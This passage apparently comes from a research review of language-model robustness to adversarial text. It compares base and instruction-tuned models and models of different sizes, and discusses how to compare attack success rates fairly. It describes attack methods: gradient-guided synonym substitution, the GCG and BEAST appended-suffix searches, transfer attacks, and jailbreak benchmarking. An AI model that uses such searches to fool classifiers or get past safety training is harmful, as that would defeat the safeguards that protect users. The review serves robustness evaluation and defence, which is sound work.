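Kodavali and Singh, who built *LANTERN*, tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that instruction-tuned models are more robust than base models. The conclusion is based on IFEval, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions. The average loss on IFEval was 2.85%, and the base Llama models lost about 4%.

However, the altered IFEval prompts contain different requirements. A ban on commas became a ban on semicolons, a request for lowercase letters became a request for capitals, and a request for two answers became a request for four. The results show how well models follow a new requirement, so the small average loss is not evidence that they tolerate rewording. Unsurprisingly, models trained to follow instructions do better on this test than models that are not.

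*LANTERN* also includes multiple-choice questions with typing errors, which provide a better comparison. It leaves synonyms for future work. The table shows the points lost on MMLU when half the words in each question contained an error.

| Model | Base: clean accuracy | Base: loss | Tuned: clean accuracy | Tuned: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6% | 5.0 | 56.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.8% | 3.4 | 50.2% | 6.6 |
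| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% | 5.8 | 68.0% | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 6.4 | 59.6% | 5.7 |

The tuned version lost less in two pairs and more in the other two. Duplicated and missing letters gave the same split. On average, the tuned models lost 6.0 points and the base models 5.2, the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. The differences for Gemma-2-2B and Mistral are less than a point, no larger than the variation Kodavali and Singh found when they regenerated the errors. They also acknowledge that questions with this many errors are often unreadable. With errors in only 10% of the words, every model in the table lost less than two points.

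Another result casts doubt on *LANTERN*'s comparisons between families. The paper names Gemma-2-2B as one of the most robust models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten answer options. The base version scored 7.4% on the original questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words contained errors. Typing errors are very unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, so something probably went wrong in the test on the original questions.

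The two studies reach opposite conclusions but mostly measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured how much the quality of open-ended answers fell when questions were garbled, while LANTERN's main comparison measured how well models followed changed requirements. Both studies also tested misspelled questions, and neither found that instruction tuning consistently helped or hurt. Alpaca lost a smaller share of its score than Llama, and Llama2-chat lost a larger share than Llama 2. On MMLU, the tuned model was more robust in two of the four pairs and less robust in the other two.

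The effect of tuning also varies by family and task when models are restricted in the words they can output. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) left the question unchanged but barred models from using some of the words they would otherwise have used in their answers. Under the mildest restriction, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B kept 48% of its correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 8% for the base model. The tuned and base versions of Gemma-3-12B kept 90% and 25%, while those of Llama-3.1-8B kept 16% and 14%. On factual questions, tuning made little difference in any family. Tuning can evidently help a model recover when its reasoning goes wrong, but these results do not show that it will help a model understand an unusual synonym in the input.

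### What carries over to classification and translation

Accuracy losses on MMLU are a poor guide to how much accuracy a sentiment classifier would lose, even though the model picks from a short list in both tasks. A knowledge question may depend on one technical word, while a film review often expresses its opinion several times. A wrong answer on MMLU may also come from missing knowledge, which matters less when judging a review.

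An attack does the most damage to the model it searched against, and this finding should apply more widely because the search works the same way for questions and reviews. Reviews altered to fool Qwen would probably make Qwen look less robust than Llama, even if an equally thorough search against Llama would have done as much damage to it.

There is less evidence for translation. Ni and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 lack the scores on unaltered text needed for a comparison. Peters and Martins tested robustness to typing errors, not synonyms, and NLLB, which is not instruction-tuned, did about as well as TowerInstruct. If translations are scored with a trained metric that reads the altered source, unusual wording may change the score even when the translation is good. Wang and colleagues' reward model had the same problem.

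A direct test of instruction tuning would run the same synonym search on a base model and its tuned version, using the same reviews or source sentences. None of these studies did that. The base model would probably need a few example answers in its prompt to produce usable labels or translations. The tuned model would need the same examples, because Zhu and colleagues found that examples alone made models more resistant to altered instructions.

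## Differences between model sizes

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. Larger models usually classify and translate more accurately, and it is natural to expect them to resist word changes better too. They have usually learned more about how people use rare words, so they should be more likely to recognise an unusual synonym. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that models with more parameters understand language more deeply and so give steadier answers.

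Yang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that larger models are more robust. They suspect that gradient-based attacks, which choose words by how much they affect the model's error, choose more precisely as models grow. A larger model could then be better at understanding synonyms, but its weak points could also be easier to find.

### A synonym attack on 13 models

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested both possibilities on three model families: Google's T5 (60 million to 11 billion parameters), Meta's OPT (125 million to 13 billion) and Llama (7 and 13 billion). They trained each model on the dataset before attacking the model, so the results apply more to specialised classifiers than to general chat models.

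For each word, the attacker computes a gradient v, the direction in which moving the word's vector would raise the model's error fastest. The attacker then picks an influential word and collects replacements with similar vectors. If replacement j changes the text's vector by r_j, the attacker chooses the one with the largest value of

|r_j · v| / ‖v‖,

which is how far the replacement moves the text along the gradient. The attacker then repeats the process on the altered text. The table shows the attack success rates on long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News), and the share of words replaced on IMDB.

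| Model | ASR, IMDB | ASR, SST-2 | ASR, AG News | Words replaced, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 84.9% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 9.3% |
| T5-220M | 94.6% | 86.2% | 41.0% | 7.2% |
| T5-770M | 83.1% | 94.0% | 29.0% | 11.4% |
| T5-3B | 64.4% | 83.5% | 21.0% | 14.1% |
| T5-11B | 66.0% or 47.5% | 76.7% | 8.1% | 13.3% |
| OPT-125M | 23.0% | 15.9% | 25.9% | 3.7% |
| OPT-350M | 19.2% | 14.4% | 27.5% | 3.1% |
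| OPT-1.3B | 18.6% | 12.9% | 28.3% | 4.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 16.8% | 11.0% | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.4% | 10.4% | 23.5% | 5.3% |
| OPT-13B | 15.0% | 18.5% | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama-7B | 13.5% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-13B | 13.0% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 8.8% |

(The published rates for T5-3B on SST-2 and T5-11B on AG News, 84.4% and 15.3%, are simply 100% minus the accuracy under attack. The table gives the usual ASR instead. The paper also has two sets of results for T5-11B on IMDB. One of them is identical to the results for an instruction-tuned version of the model, so someone probably copied or swapped a row.)

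Size helped most clearly for T5 on AG News, where the attack success rate fell with each increase in size, from 58% to 8%, and for OPT on IMDB, where it fell from 23% to 15%. Results on SST-2 were less regular. The largest T5 model was slightly less robust than the smallest, and the 770-million-parameter model was the least robust. OPT improved steadily up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the attack success rate then rose from 10% to almost 19% at 13 billion. The two Llama models differed little, except on AG News, where the larger one did better, and on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia topics, where it did worse.

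Yang and colleagues also attacked Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of T5, on IMDB. The attack success rates, from the smallest model to the largest, were 90%, 89%, 87%, 75% and 66%. If the two 11-billion-parameter rows were swapped by mistake, the last figure should be 48%, and the rate still falls with each increase in size. This is rare evidence about word-level attacks on different sizes of an instruction-tuned model, although all these models were further trained on IMDB.

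The attack succeeded more often on Flan-T5 than on ordinary T5 at three of the four smaller sizes, by four to eleven percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's instruction tuning included data similar to IMDB, which might make the most influential words easier for an attacker to find. The comparison at 11 billion parameters depends on which row is right.

### How many words the attack replaced

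Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama are more robust than T5. But the attack replaced about 13% of the words in IMDB reviews for T5-11B and 7% for OPT-13B. In an average review of 279 words, that is about 37 words for T5 and 19 for OPT.

The meaning of this average depends on which reviews it covers. Yang and colleagues define the replacement rate as the amount of change needed to alter the model's answer, which suggests they averaged over successful attacks. In that case, the attack fooled OPT mainly on reviews where a few changes were enough, and the figure does not show how many words the attacker tried on the rest. If the average covers all reviews, the attacker stopped changing OPT's reviews much earlier. The attack's low success rate on OPT might then be due as much to a weaker search as to a more robust model.

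Another experiment shows that the strength of this search depends on the victim's design. Yang and colleagues gave the OPT models a classification head, a small output layer with one score per label, instead of having them generate words. On IMDB, the attack's success rate rose from 23% to 32% for the 125-million-parameter model but changed by less than two percentage points for models with 1.3 billion parameters or more. Going from the smallest OPT model to the largest lowered the success rate by 15 points with the head and by eight points without it, so the apparent benefit of size almost doubled when only the form of the answer changed. Yang and colleagues think the attack finds a damaging direction more easily when the model has a classification head.

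The replacement rates are less of a problem for comparisons within a family. On IMDB, the attack replaced more words in reviews given to the larger OPT models yet succeeded less often, which strengthens the case that size helped OPT on that dataset. On SST-2, the sudden rise in attack success at 13 billion parameters came with a higher replacement rate (7.2% instead of 5.5%), so a more thorough search may explain part of the rise.

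Yang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations, at least for the smaller models: that they had stored the models' parameters at reduced precision to save memory, and that they had trained only a small set of added parameters. Changing the precision moved the success rate by less than two percentage points for T5-770M and OPT-1.3B, and training all the parameters made even less difference for models with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

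They report no human check of the altered texts. In one restaurant review, the attack changed "messed up 2 orders" to "eventhough up 2 orders", which removes a complaint and leaves nonsense. Attacks that succeed by destroying the text's meaning in this way may make up a larger share of all successes for the more capable models.

A second study of synonym attacks found little benefit from size. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) used TextFooler and a gradient-based attack on models trained to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The attacks' average success rate across the three tasks was 41% for both sizes of RoBERTa. For BERT, it was 47% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger, although the paper's text says the rate fell with size. The rates for three sizes of GPT-2, an early text-generating model,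 were 44%, 41% and 44%.

Turbal and colleagues trained the models on one kind of biased text and then on another, which usually made them easier to attack. The paper's abstract describes larger models as more resilient in the sense that this increase in vulnerability was generally smaller for them.

### Attacks that add text

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of sizes, using ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences in the amount of pretraining data cannot explain the results within that family. Howe and colleagues added classification heads, trained each model on 20,000 examples per task, and used at least three random seeds for most tests.

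The attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text instead of replacing words. In one example, an ordinary email about a scheduling failure ends with unrelated words such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The simplest attack tries random strings of ten tokens. A stronger one, GCG, uses gradients to improve the ten tokens over several rounds. The third, BEAST, builds a 25-token string one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step.

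On IMDB film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two conversations is less harmful, but not on spam.

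Better task performance may explain part of the benefit of larger size. The smallest Pythia model classified 86% of unaltered film reviews correctly and the largest 96%, while both were at least 98% accurate on spam. But accuracy on the word-length task also rose, from 88% to 96%, without any gain in robustness.

Howe and colleagues also varied how much computing the attacker used. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the amount of computing, they fitted

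log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b.

While the success rate ρ is small, doubling the attack compute κ multiplies ρ by about 2ᵃ. If a = 0.5, quadrupling the compute roughly doubles the success rate. More compute raised the success rate smoothly at every model size, so a test at one attack strength can give a misleading impression of robustness. The larger Pythia models needed more rounds of attack to reach a given success rate, whereas the Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size.

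### Training on attacked texts

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from texts altered to fool it. In each round, they attacked 200 texts, added the altered versions to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and unaltered texts. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

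Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round takes more compute for a larger model, so they used more compute in total. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against strings at the end of the text, the larger models also resisted most strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through it, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. Smaller models gained more when trained on random strings and tested with GCG, though GCG still succeeded against them more than half the time.

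Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph of attack compute against training compute with logarithmic scales, the slope was below one for every model size, so an attacker can keep up while increasing compute by a smaller factor than the developer. If the slope were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute the attacker needs.

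For larger models, the attacker needed more compute relative to the compute used for training. Howe and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but this means extrapolating well beyond 11.6 billion parameters. The slope also compares growth in compute, not total compute. A developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker in this calculation uses compute for each text.

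These results apply only partly to synonym attacks. An added string leaves the original text intact, so the correct label is rarely in doubt, and a model can learn to ignore strange text at the end. It cannot ignore synonyms, because they replace words it needs to read. Even the largest models' resistance did not extend to strings at the beginning, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect against synonyms. The more general findings are more likely to apply: the benefit of size varies by task, and training against a particular attack can help much more than adding parameters.

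### Newer instruction-tuned families

Recent comparisons of instruction-following models mostly use rewording without an adversarial search. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests three sizes of Llama 3.1 on altered school mathematics problems. The word replacements include synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words. The unrobustness score is the percentage of problems on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

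| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Spelling errors | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of 13 kinds | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The 70-billion-parameter model was much steadier than the smallest. The largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one, though on word replacement they differed by only about four problems out of roughly 100. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes such as spelling, but the fall from 12 to 1 for word replacement does not fit that. Negation remained difficult at every size. Negating a problem often changes its correct answer, so the negation row partly measures whether the model notices that the problem has changed.

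Larger models were not always more robust in such tests. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reworded whole problems and found Qwen3-235B less stable than Qwen3-30B, while two Hermes models with 70 and 405 billion parameters did not differ significantly. The benefit of size also depends on the kind of change. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupted steps in models' reasoning and found that size helped greatly with mathematical errors but hardly at all with unnecessary steps.

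Dubrovsky and colleagues ran word-level attacks within the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families, but they always targeted the larger model, so their design cannot show which size is more robust.

Measurements inside the models also leave it unclear whether larger models are more robust. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal vectors for clean texts and for texts with typing errors, wrong homophones and similar noise. In Qwen2.5, the difference between the two was larger in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by a factor of 1.6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.1 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Noise seems to build up more inside the larger model, but this need not cause more mistakes. Llama-3-8B showed about five times as much internal change at its last layer as the smaller Phi-3.5, yet it kept 87%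 to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

No published study appears to compare word-level attacks on translation across different sizes of one instruction-tuned model family. Peters and Martins found that newer and larger language models handled typing errors much better than older translation systems did, but the newer models also had more complex training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

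### Why size is hard to isolate

Accuracy before the attack usually rises with model size, which can distort the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a small model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack makes it fail on 16 of them, for an ASR of 20%. A larger model classifies the same 80 correctly, plus 15 harder ones. The attack makes it fail on 12 of the 80 and nine of the 15, for an ASR of 21/95 = 22%. The larger model appears less robust only because its ASR also includes the 15 harder reviews, which the small model misclassified before the attack. On the 80 reviews that both models classified correctly, the larger model withstood more attacks.

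The amount of training data often varies with model size too. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion. The extra data could make up for some of the small model's disadvantage. Between families, the amount of data may matter more than size. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found that the largest mT5 model, with 13 billion parameters, was the most robust to real typing errors in its family. But the mT5 models lost 2.3% on average, while Falcon and BLOOM, with 7 billion parameters each, lost 3.7% and 4.3%. The paper's main explanation is that mT5 was trained on more text.

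Instruction tuning and safety training add further differences. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were better than smaller ones at resisting attempts to make them answer harmful requests. They attribute this to safety training, which the classifiers in their other tests did not have. Parameter count can also be an ambiguous measure of size. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so its total size is a poor guide to how much computation an answer takes.

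A cleaner test could start with a family such as Pythia, whose members share their training text. Researchers would give every size the same instruction tuning and repeat it with several random seeds, because a single unlucky run could produce an exception like OPT-13B on SST-2. They would then create new attacks against each model with equal effort, compare the models on reviews that all of them had classified correctly, and ask people to label the altered texts.

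Such a test also needs to separate the effect of the search from the effect of changing words at all. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *How Perturbations Propagate*. For every token that their gradient-based attack changed, they put a random token in the same position in a second copy of the text. The attack disrupted the output more than the random changes did in all six models they tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. A test of synonyms could use the same design but choose the random replacements from the attacker's own list of synonyms. If a larger model withstood the random synonyms better than a smaller one but failed just as often under the search, it would handle ordinary variation in wording better without being any safer from an attacker.

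For translation, the researchers would also need a new reference translation for each altered sentence, so that a larger model would not lose points for translating the new words more faithfully.

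## Comparing models on the same items with the same attack effort

Suppose an attack turns 30% of model A's correct labels wrong and 20% of model B's. It seems to follow that B is more robust, but that conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Both rates cover the same items.
2. The attacker could make the same changes to the texts given to each model.
3. The search was equally strong against both models.
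4. The same rule decided what counted as a successful attack.
5. The difference between the rates is larger than chance would produce.

If any of these is false, the ranking may be wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about jailbreaks in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things, such as the result of one attempt and the best result of many. The paper likens this to a medical trial that makes an invalid comparison between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on the old one. Even when the items, changes and search all match, the success rule or chance can still make the ranking wrong.

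### The same items

Take 100 invented film reviews. Model A labels 90 of them correctly, and model B labels 60 of those 90 correctly and no others.

| Reviews | Number | A's failures under attack | B's failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct at first | 60 | 9 (15%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only A correct at first | 30 | 18 (60%) | not attacked |
| All reviews in the model's ASR | 90 for A, 60 for B | 27 (30%) | 12 (20%) |

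As in the earlier example with two model sizes, A's attack success rate is higher only because it includes harder reviews. A model is probably less confident in its answers to these, so a smaller change to the text can alter them. On the 60 reviews that both models classify correctly, A is more robust. A also ends up with more correct answers, 63 against 48.

Published totals usually don't show whether this has happened. In the tests by Formento and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified 61.6% of the news items correctly and Mistral-7B-Instruct 66.0%. The items that both classified correctly could make up from 28% to 62% of the total, and the attack might have succeeded much more or less often on those than on the rest.

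The remedy is to compare the models only on items that all of them answer correctly before the attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this for reward models, which score the quality of answers. They removed every prompt on which any model preferred a bad answer to the good one, then used the same 100 of the rest for every model. In their test of three sizes of one model family, simple character and word edits succeeded 86% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% against the one with 3 billion and 84% against the one with 8 billion. If they chose the prompts the same way for that test, differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain why the 3-billion model resisted the edits best.

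Using only shared items shrinks the sample, and quickly as more models join the comparison. If ten models each answered 80% of items correctly and made their mistakes independently, only about 11% of the items would remain. Real models tend to make mistakes on the same items, so more would remain, but the selection would still depend on the weakest model. Adding a weak model to the test could therefore change the scores of all the others.

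The remaining items are also easier than those the models will be given in use. In the invented case, A fails under attack on 60% of the reviews that only it could label correctly. Results on the shared items leave out this failure rate, which anyone planning to use A needs to know. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting both the attack success rate on shared items, to compare the models, and accuracy under attack on all items, to show how many correct answers each model still gives. With many models, comparing them two at a time keeps more of the data, but A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each on a different set of items.

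Translation needs a different version of this control, because a translation is rarely just right or wrong. A tester could keep only the sentences that both systems translate to a set standard before the attack. Without such a rule, a system may look robust because its translations started out poor and had less quality to lose.

### The same permitted changes

The limits on an attack include how many words it may replace, where it gets the replacements, and how similar the new text must be to the original. Looser limits give the attacker more chances, so a model attacked under them tends to look weaker.

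Formento and colleagues tried 20 synonyms per word on GPT-4o but apparently only 10 on Llama in their main test. One of their smaller Llama tests also used 20, which allows a fairer comparison. Each 20-synonym result comes from about 100 texts.

| Dataset | Llama, main test | Llama, 20 synonyms | GPT-4o, 20 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 19.7% | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| AG News (news topics) | 30.7% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
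| StrategyQA (true-or-false questions) | 45.7% | 60.0% | 29.7% |

GPT-4o does better on all three datasets whether or not the limits are matched. Matching them widens its lead on film reviews and StrategyQA and narrows it on news. The models were still not tested on the same items, and GPT-4o was far more accurate than Llama on news before the attack.

Models should face the same limit on how many words an attack may replace, but the number actually replaced can differ because most attacks stop at the first wrong answer. If an attack may replace ten words and succeeds after two on one model and after eight on another, the difference is evidence that the second model is harder to fool. Unequal replacement rates, like those in Yang and colleagues' tests, therefore do not by themselves show that the models faced different limits.

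### Calls, time and computation

A longer search finds more adversarial texts, even under the same limits. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing jailbreaks, records an attacker's effort as the number of model runs, the elapsed time, and the number of arithmetic operations. It also separates the effort of finding a harmful prompt from that of sampling answers to it. This separation is useful for word-level attacks too, because an attack that searches on a surrogate model may use a lot of compute and still send the victim only one text.

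The three measures can give different results. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports times for several word-replacement attacks on long film reviews. One of them, TextFooler, took an average of 1,034 seconds per review against a version of Llama 2 trained to classify reviews, and 32 seconds against BERT. If a tester stopped both attacks after 32 seconds, Llama would face about 3% of a normal attack and would look robust because it is slow. Giving both attacks the same amount of computation would have a similar effect, because each call to a larger model uses more.

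An equal number of calls is usually the best basis for comparing models because it gives the attacker the same number of chances to learn from each model's answers. Time and money matter more for estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to fool each model.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for call budgets in comparisons of jailbreaks. Every black-box attack has to call its target, and testers can count those calls even when a company keeps the size of its model secret. The paper counts each separately generated response as one call, even when several arrive together. Asking a model for 20 guesses in a single reply counts as one call, while asking the same question 20 times counts as 20. Calls to any other model that helps the attacker go into a separate total.

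Their main measure is ASR@B, the share of items on which the attack succeeds within B calls. Plotting it for every budget from one call to B gives a curve that shows much more than the final rate. In one of their tests, one attack led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100, so a tester who used only one of these budgets would have missed the reversal.

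The results of Formento and colleagues allow a rough curve for a word-level attack. These figures are for news items given to Llama, about 100 at each setting:

| Synonyms tried per word | Average calls per text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 24 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 44 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 75 | 24.6% |
| 50 | 132 | 30.9% |

The success rate is still rising at 132 calls, so none of these figures is Llama's true failure rate. The curve also combines two effects, since trying more synonyms both takes more calls and lets in worse replacements. A clean test of effort would fix the list of synonyms and vary only the number of calls the attacker can make.

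### How a small budget can make a model look robust

A weak search for attacks can make a defence look much more effective than it is. Tamber and colleagues compared two retrievers, which are models that rank passages by their relevance to a search query. One had ordinary training, and the other also trained on passages with simple character and word edits. The attacker made the same kinds of edits to an irrelevant passage and succeeded if that passage ranked first.

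| Search | Most passages tried | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (up to 128 steps) | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Stronger (up to 512 steps) | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The trained model seems to stop almost all attacks by the weaker search, but an attacker with 16 times as many attempts beats it more than three-quarters of the time. The defence delays attacks much more than it prevents them. If each failure counts as 512 steps, the stronger search needed an average of 263 steps against the trained model and 63 against the ordinary one.

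This experiment used retrievers and allowed single-character changes, so its percentages don't apply to chat models that classify reviews. The problem should be general, though, because any search can miss a weak point by stopping too early.

A very large budget has a drawback too, because once an attack succeeds nearly every time against every model, its success rate no longer distinguishes them. The number of steps or calls needed for success can still show a difference. Gradient-guided edits succeeded 100% of the time against both the ordinary retriever and the one with the broadest defensive training, but took an average of 16 steps against the first and 24 against the second.

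Giving an attack more effort should also not allow it to make larger changes to the text. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 113 word replacements, by which point half of the passage was about caffeine and muscles. That may be a fair test of a retriever if the passage remains irrelevant to the query, but replacing 113 words in a film review would make it a different review.

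### Why five tries are not one

An attacker who makes several attempts and needs only one to succeed has an obvious advantage. If each attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, although no single attempt is more effective.

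When some items are harder to attack than others, this formula does not correctly convert a one-try rate into a five-try rate, so it can't be used to put results from different papers in one table. Suppose every altered version of any review has a 20% chance of fooling model C, while model D always fails on a quarter of the reviews and never on the rest. With one try per review, the attack succeeds on 20% of reviews with C and 25% with D, so C looks more robust. With five tries, it succeeds on 67% with C and still 25% with D, so D looks more robust.

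Real models probably fall between C and D. Wang and colleagues' TDOA attack on GPT-4o did better with five tries, but by much less than the formula predicts. The only reliable way to compare two models' five-try rates is to give both models five tries.

### When the attack decides which model looks weaker

An equal number of calls does not guarantee an equally strong search, because a method can suit one model better than another, as Formento and colleagues' results on AG News show. The table includes a version of their confidence elicitation attack that first ranks the words, and two runs at a temperature of 0.7, where the models' answers vary more.

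| Attack | Success, Llama-3-8B | Success, Mistral-7B | Model that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSPAttack | 26.7% | 20.0% | Llama |
| TextHoaxer | 19.4% | 26.4% | Mistral |
| Confidence elicitation | 30.7% | 38.3% | Mistral |
| Confidence elicitation, words ranked | 34.1% | 49.6% | Mistral |
| SSPAttack, temperature 0.7 | 19.1% | 10.8% | Llama |
| Confidence elicitation, temperature 0.7 | 39.9% | 78.4% | Mistral |

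Testing with SSPAttack alone would suggest that Mistral is more robust than Llama, while testing with confidence elicitation alone would suggest the opposite. Different items cannot explain the reversal, since each model's accuracy before the attack was almost the same in both tests. The two attacks also rank the models differently on film reviews, but there Mistral looks weaker under SSPAttack.

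The call counts may partly explain this. Confidence elicitation used an average of 43 calls per news item on both models, whether or not it succeeded. SSPAttack, as on film reviews, stopped after a few calls when its first heavy rewrite left the label unchanged. Its success rate therefore depends heavily on whether a few drastic rewrites change the answer, and they seem to have done so more often with Llama. Mistral's stated confidence matched its accuracy on news slightly less well than Llama's did, so better information from Mistral probably does not explain the greater success of confidence elicitation on that model.

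A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may have missed a change that would fool the model. SSPAttack must have missed almost half of the news items on which confidence elicitation fooled Mistral, even if every item it did find was one of these. SSPAttack's 20.0% success rate therefore underestimates Mistral's weakness, and confidence elicitation's 38.3% may too.

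Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, found another reversal when they adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. They attacked three classifiers trained on reviews, headlines and social media posts. On average, TextFooler did the most damage to a model trained only on Ukrainian, and BERT-Attack to a multilingual sentence encoder. TextFooler also used more effort, calling the Ukrainian model about 113 times per review, compared with about 30 for BERT-Attack.

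Differences in the attacker's access can bias a comparison in the same way. If a researcher attacks an open model using gradients and a commercial model using only its output labels, the commercial model will probably look more robust, even if the two are equally easy to fool. A comparison of the models themselves should use only the information that both provide. But a real attacker can download the open model and use its gradients, so a security assessment should also report results from that stronger attack.

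Software errors can weaken a search too. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting existing attack programs raised success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and attack methods. Some of the errors involved the hidden markers that chat models use to detect where a message ends. These markers differ between model families, so a program may handle one family correctly but make another look more or less robust than it is.

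### Adaptive and transferred attacks

Researchers can save a great deal of work by making one set of adversarial examples and giving it to every model. This test is usually unfair to the model that the attacker used to make the examples, even though all the models face identical texts.

Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on long film reviews against five models, then tested the examples made against each model on the others. This table shows part of their results. They did not search for word changes against ChatGPT. Baichuan is an open model family from a Chinese company.

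| Model the examples were made against | Success on BERT | Success on Llama | Success on Baichuan | Success on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.0% | 8.7% | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| Llama | 16.6% | 86.1% | 27.2% | 16.2% |
| Baichuan | 18.3% | 16.0% | 89.3% | 14.8% |

Between Llama and Baichuan, the model that the adversarial examples were made against looks far less robust. When an adaptive attack searches for examples against each model separately, the two are almost equal, at 86.1% and 89.3%. Examples made against a third model, BERT, are also misleading, because they fool Baichuan more than twice as often as they fool Llama, a difference that nearly disappears in the adaptive attacks. ChatGPT's low rates are weak evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attack.

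Li and colleagues attribute the poor transfer largely to differences in importance scores, which an attack uses to decide which words to change first. They scored one sentence with both models and found sharp peaks in BERT's scores but nearly flat scores for Llama, and they report the same pattern in other sentences. An attack on BERT would concentrate on a few words that may affect Llama's output much less.

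This is probably only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues attacked Llama by changing words in random order, the attack still succeeded on 75% of reviews, compared with 84% when it used Llama's importance scores, but it changed almost twice as many words. Choosing the right words first evidently helps, but changing other words can also work. Attacks also stop as soon as the victim model makes a mistake, so the final text may be just harmful enough to fool that model without changing other models' answers.

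Adversarial examples can transfer better when they are designed to. Li and colleagues' own method raised the success rate of Llama's examples on ChatGPT from 16% to 39%. The method also added typing errors, meaningless user names and paraphrases, so part of the improvement may come from this wider range of changes.

Mudryi and Ignatenko's test of GPT-4o shows how hard transferred results are to interpret. They took altered texts that had fooled their Ukrainian classifiers and gave GPT-4o both these and the originals, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Each row covers 600 texts.

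| Attack and dataset | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, reviews | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
| TextFooler, headlines | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| TextFooler, social media posts | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| BERT-Attack, reviews | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| BERT-Attack, headlines | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| BERT-Attack, social media posts | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

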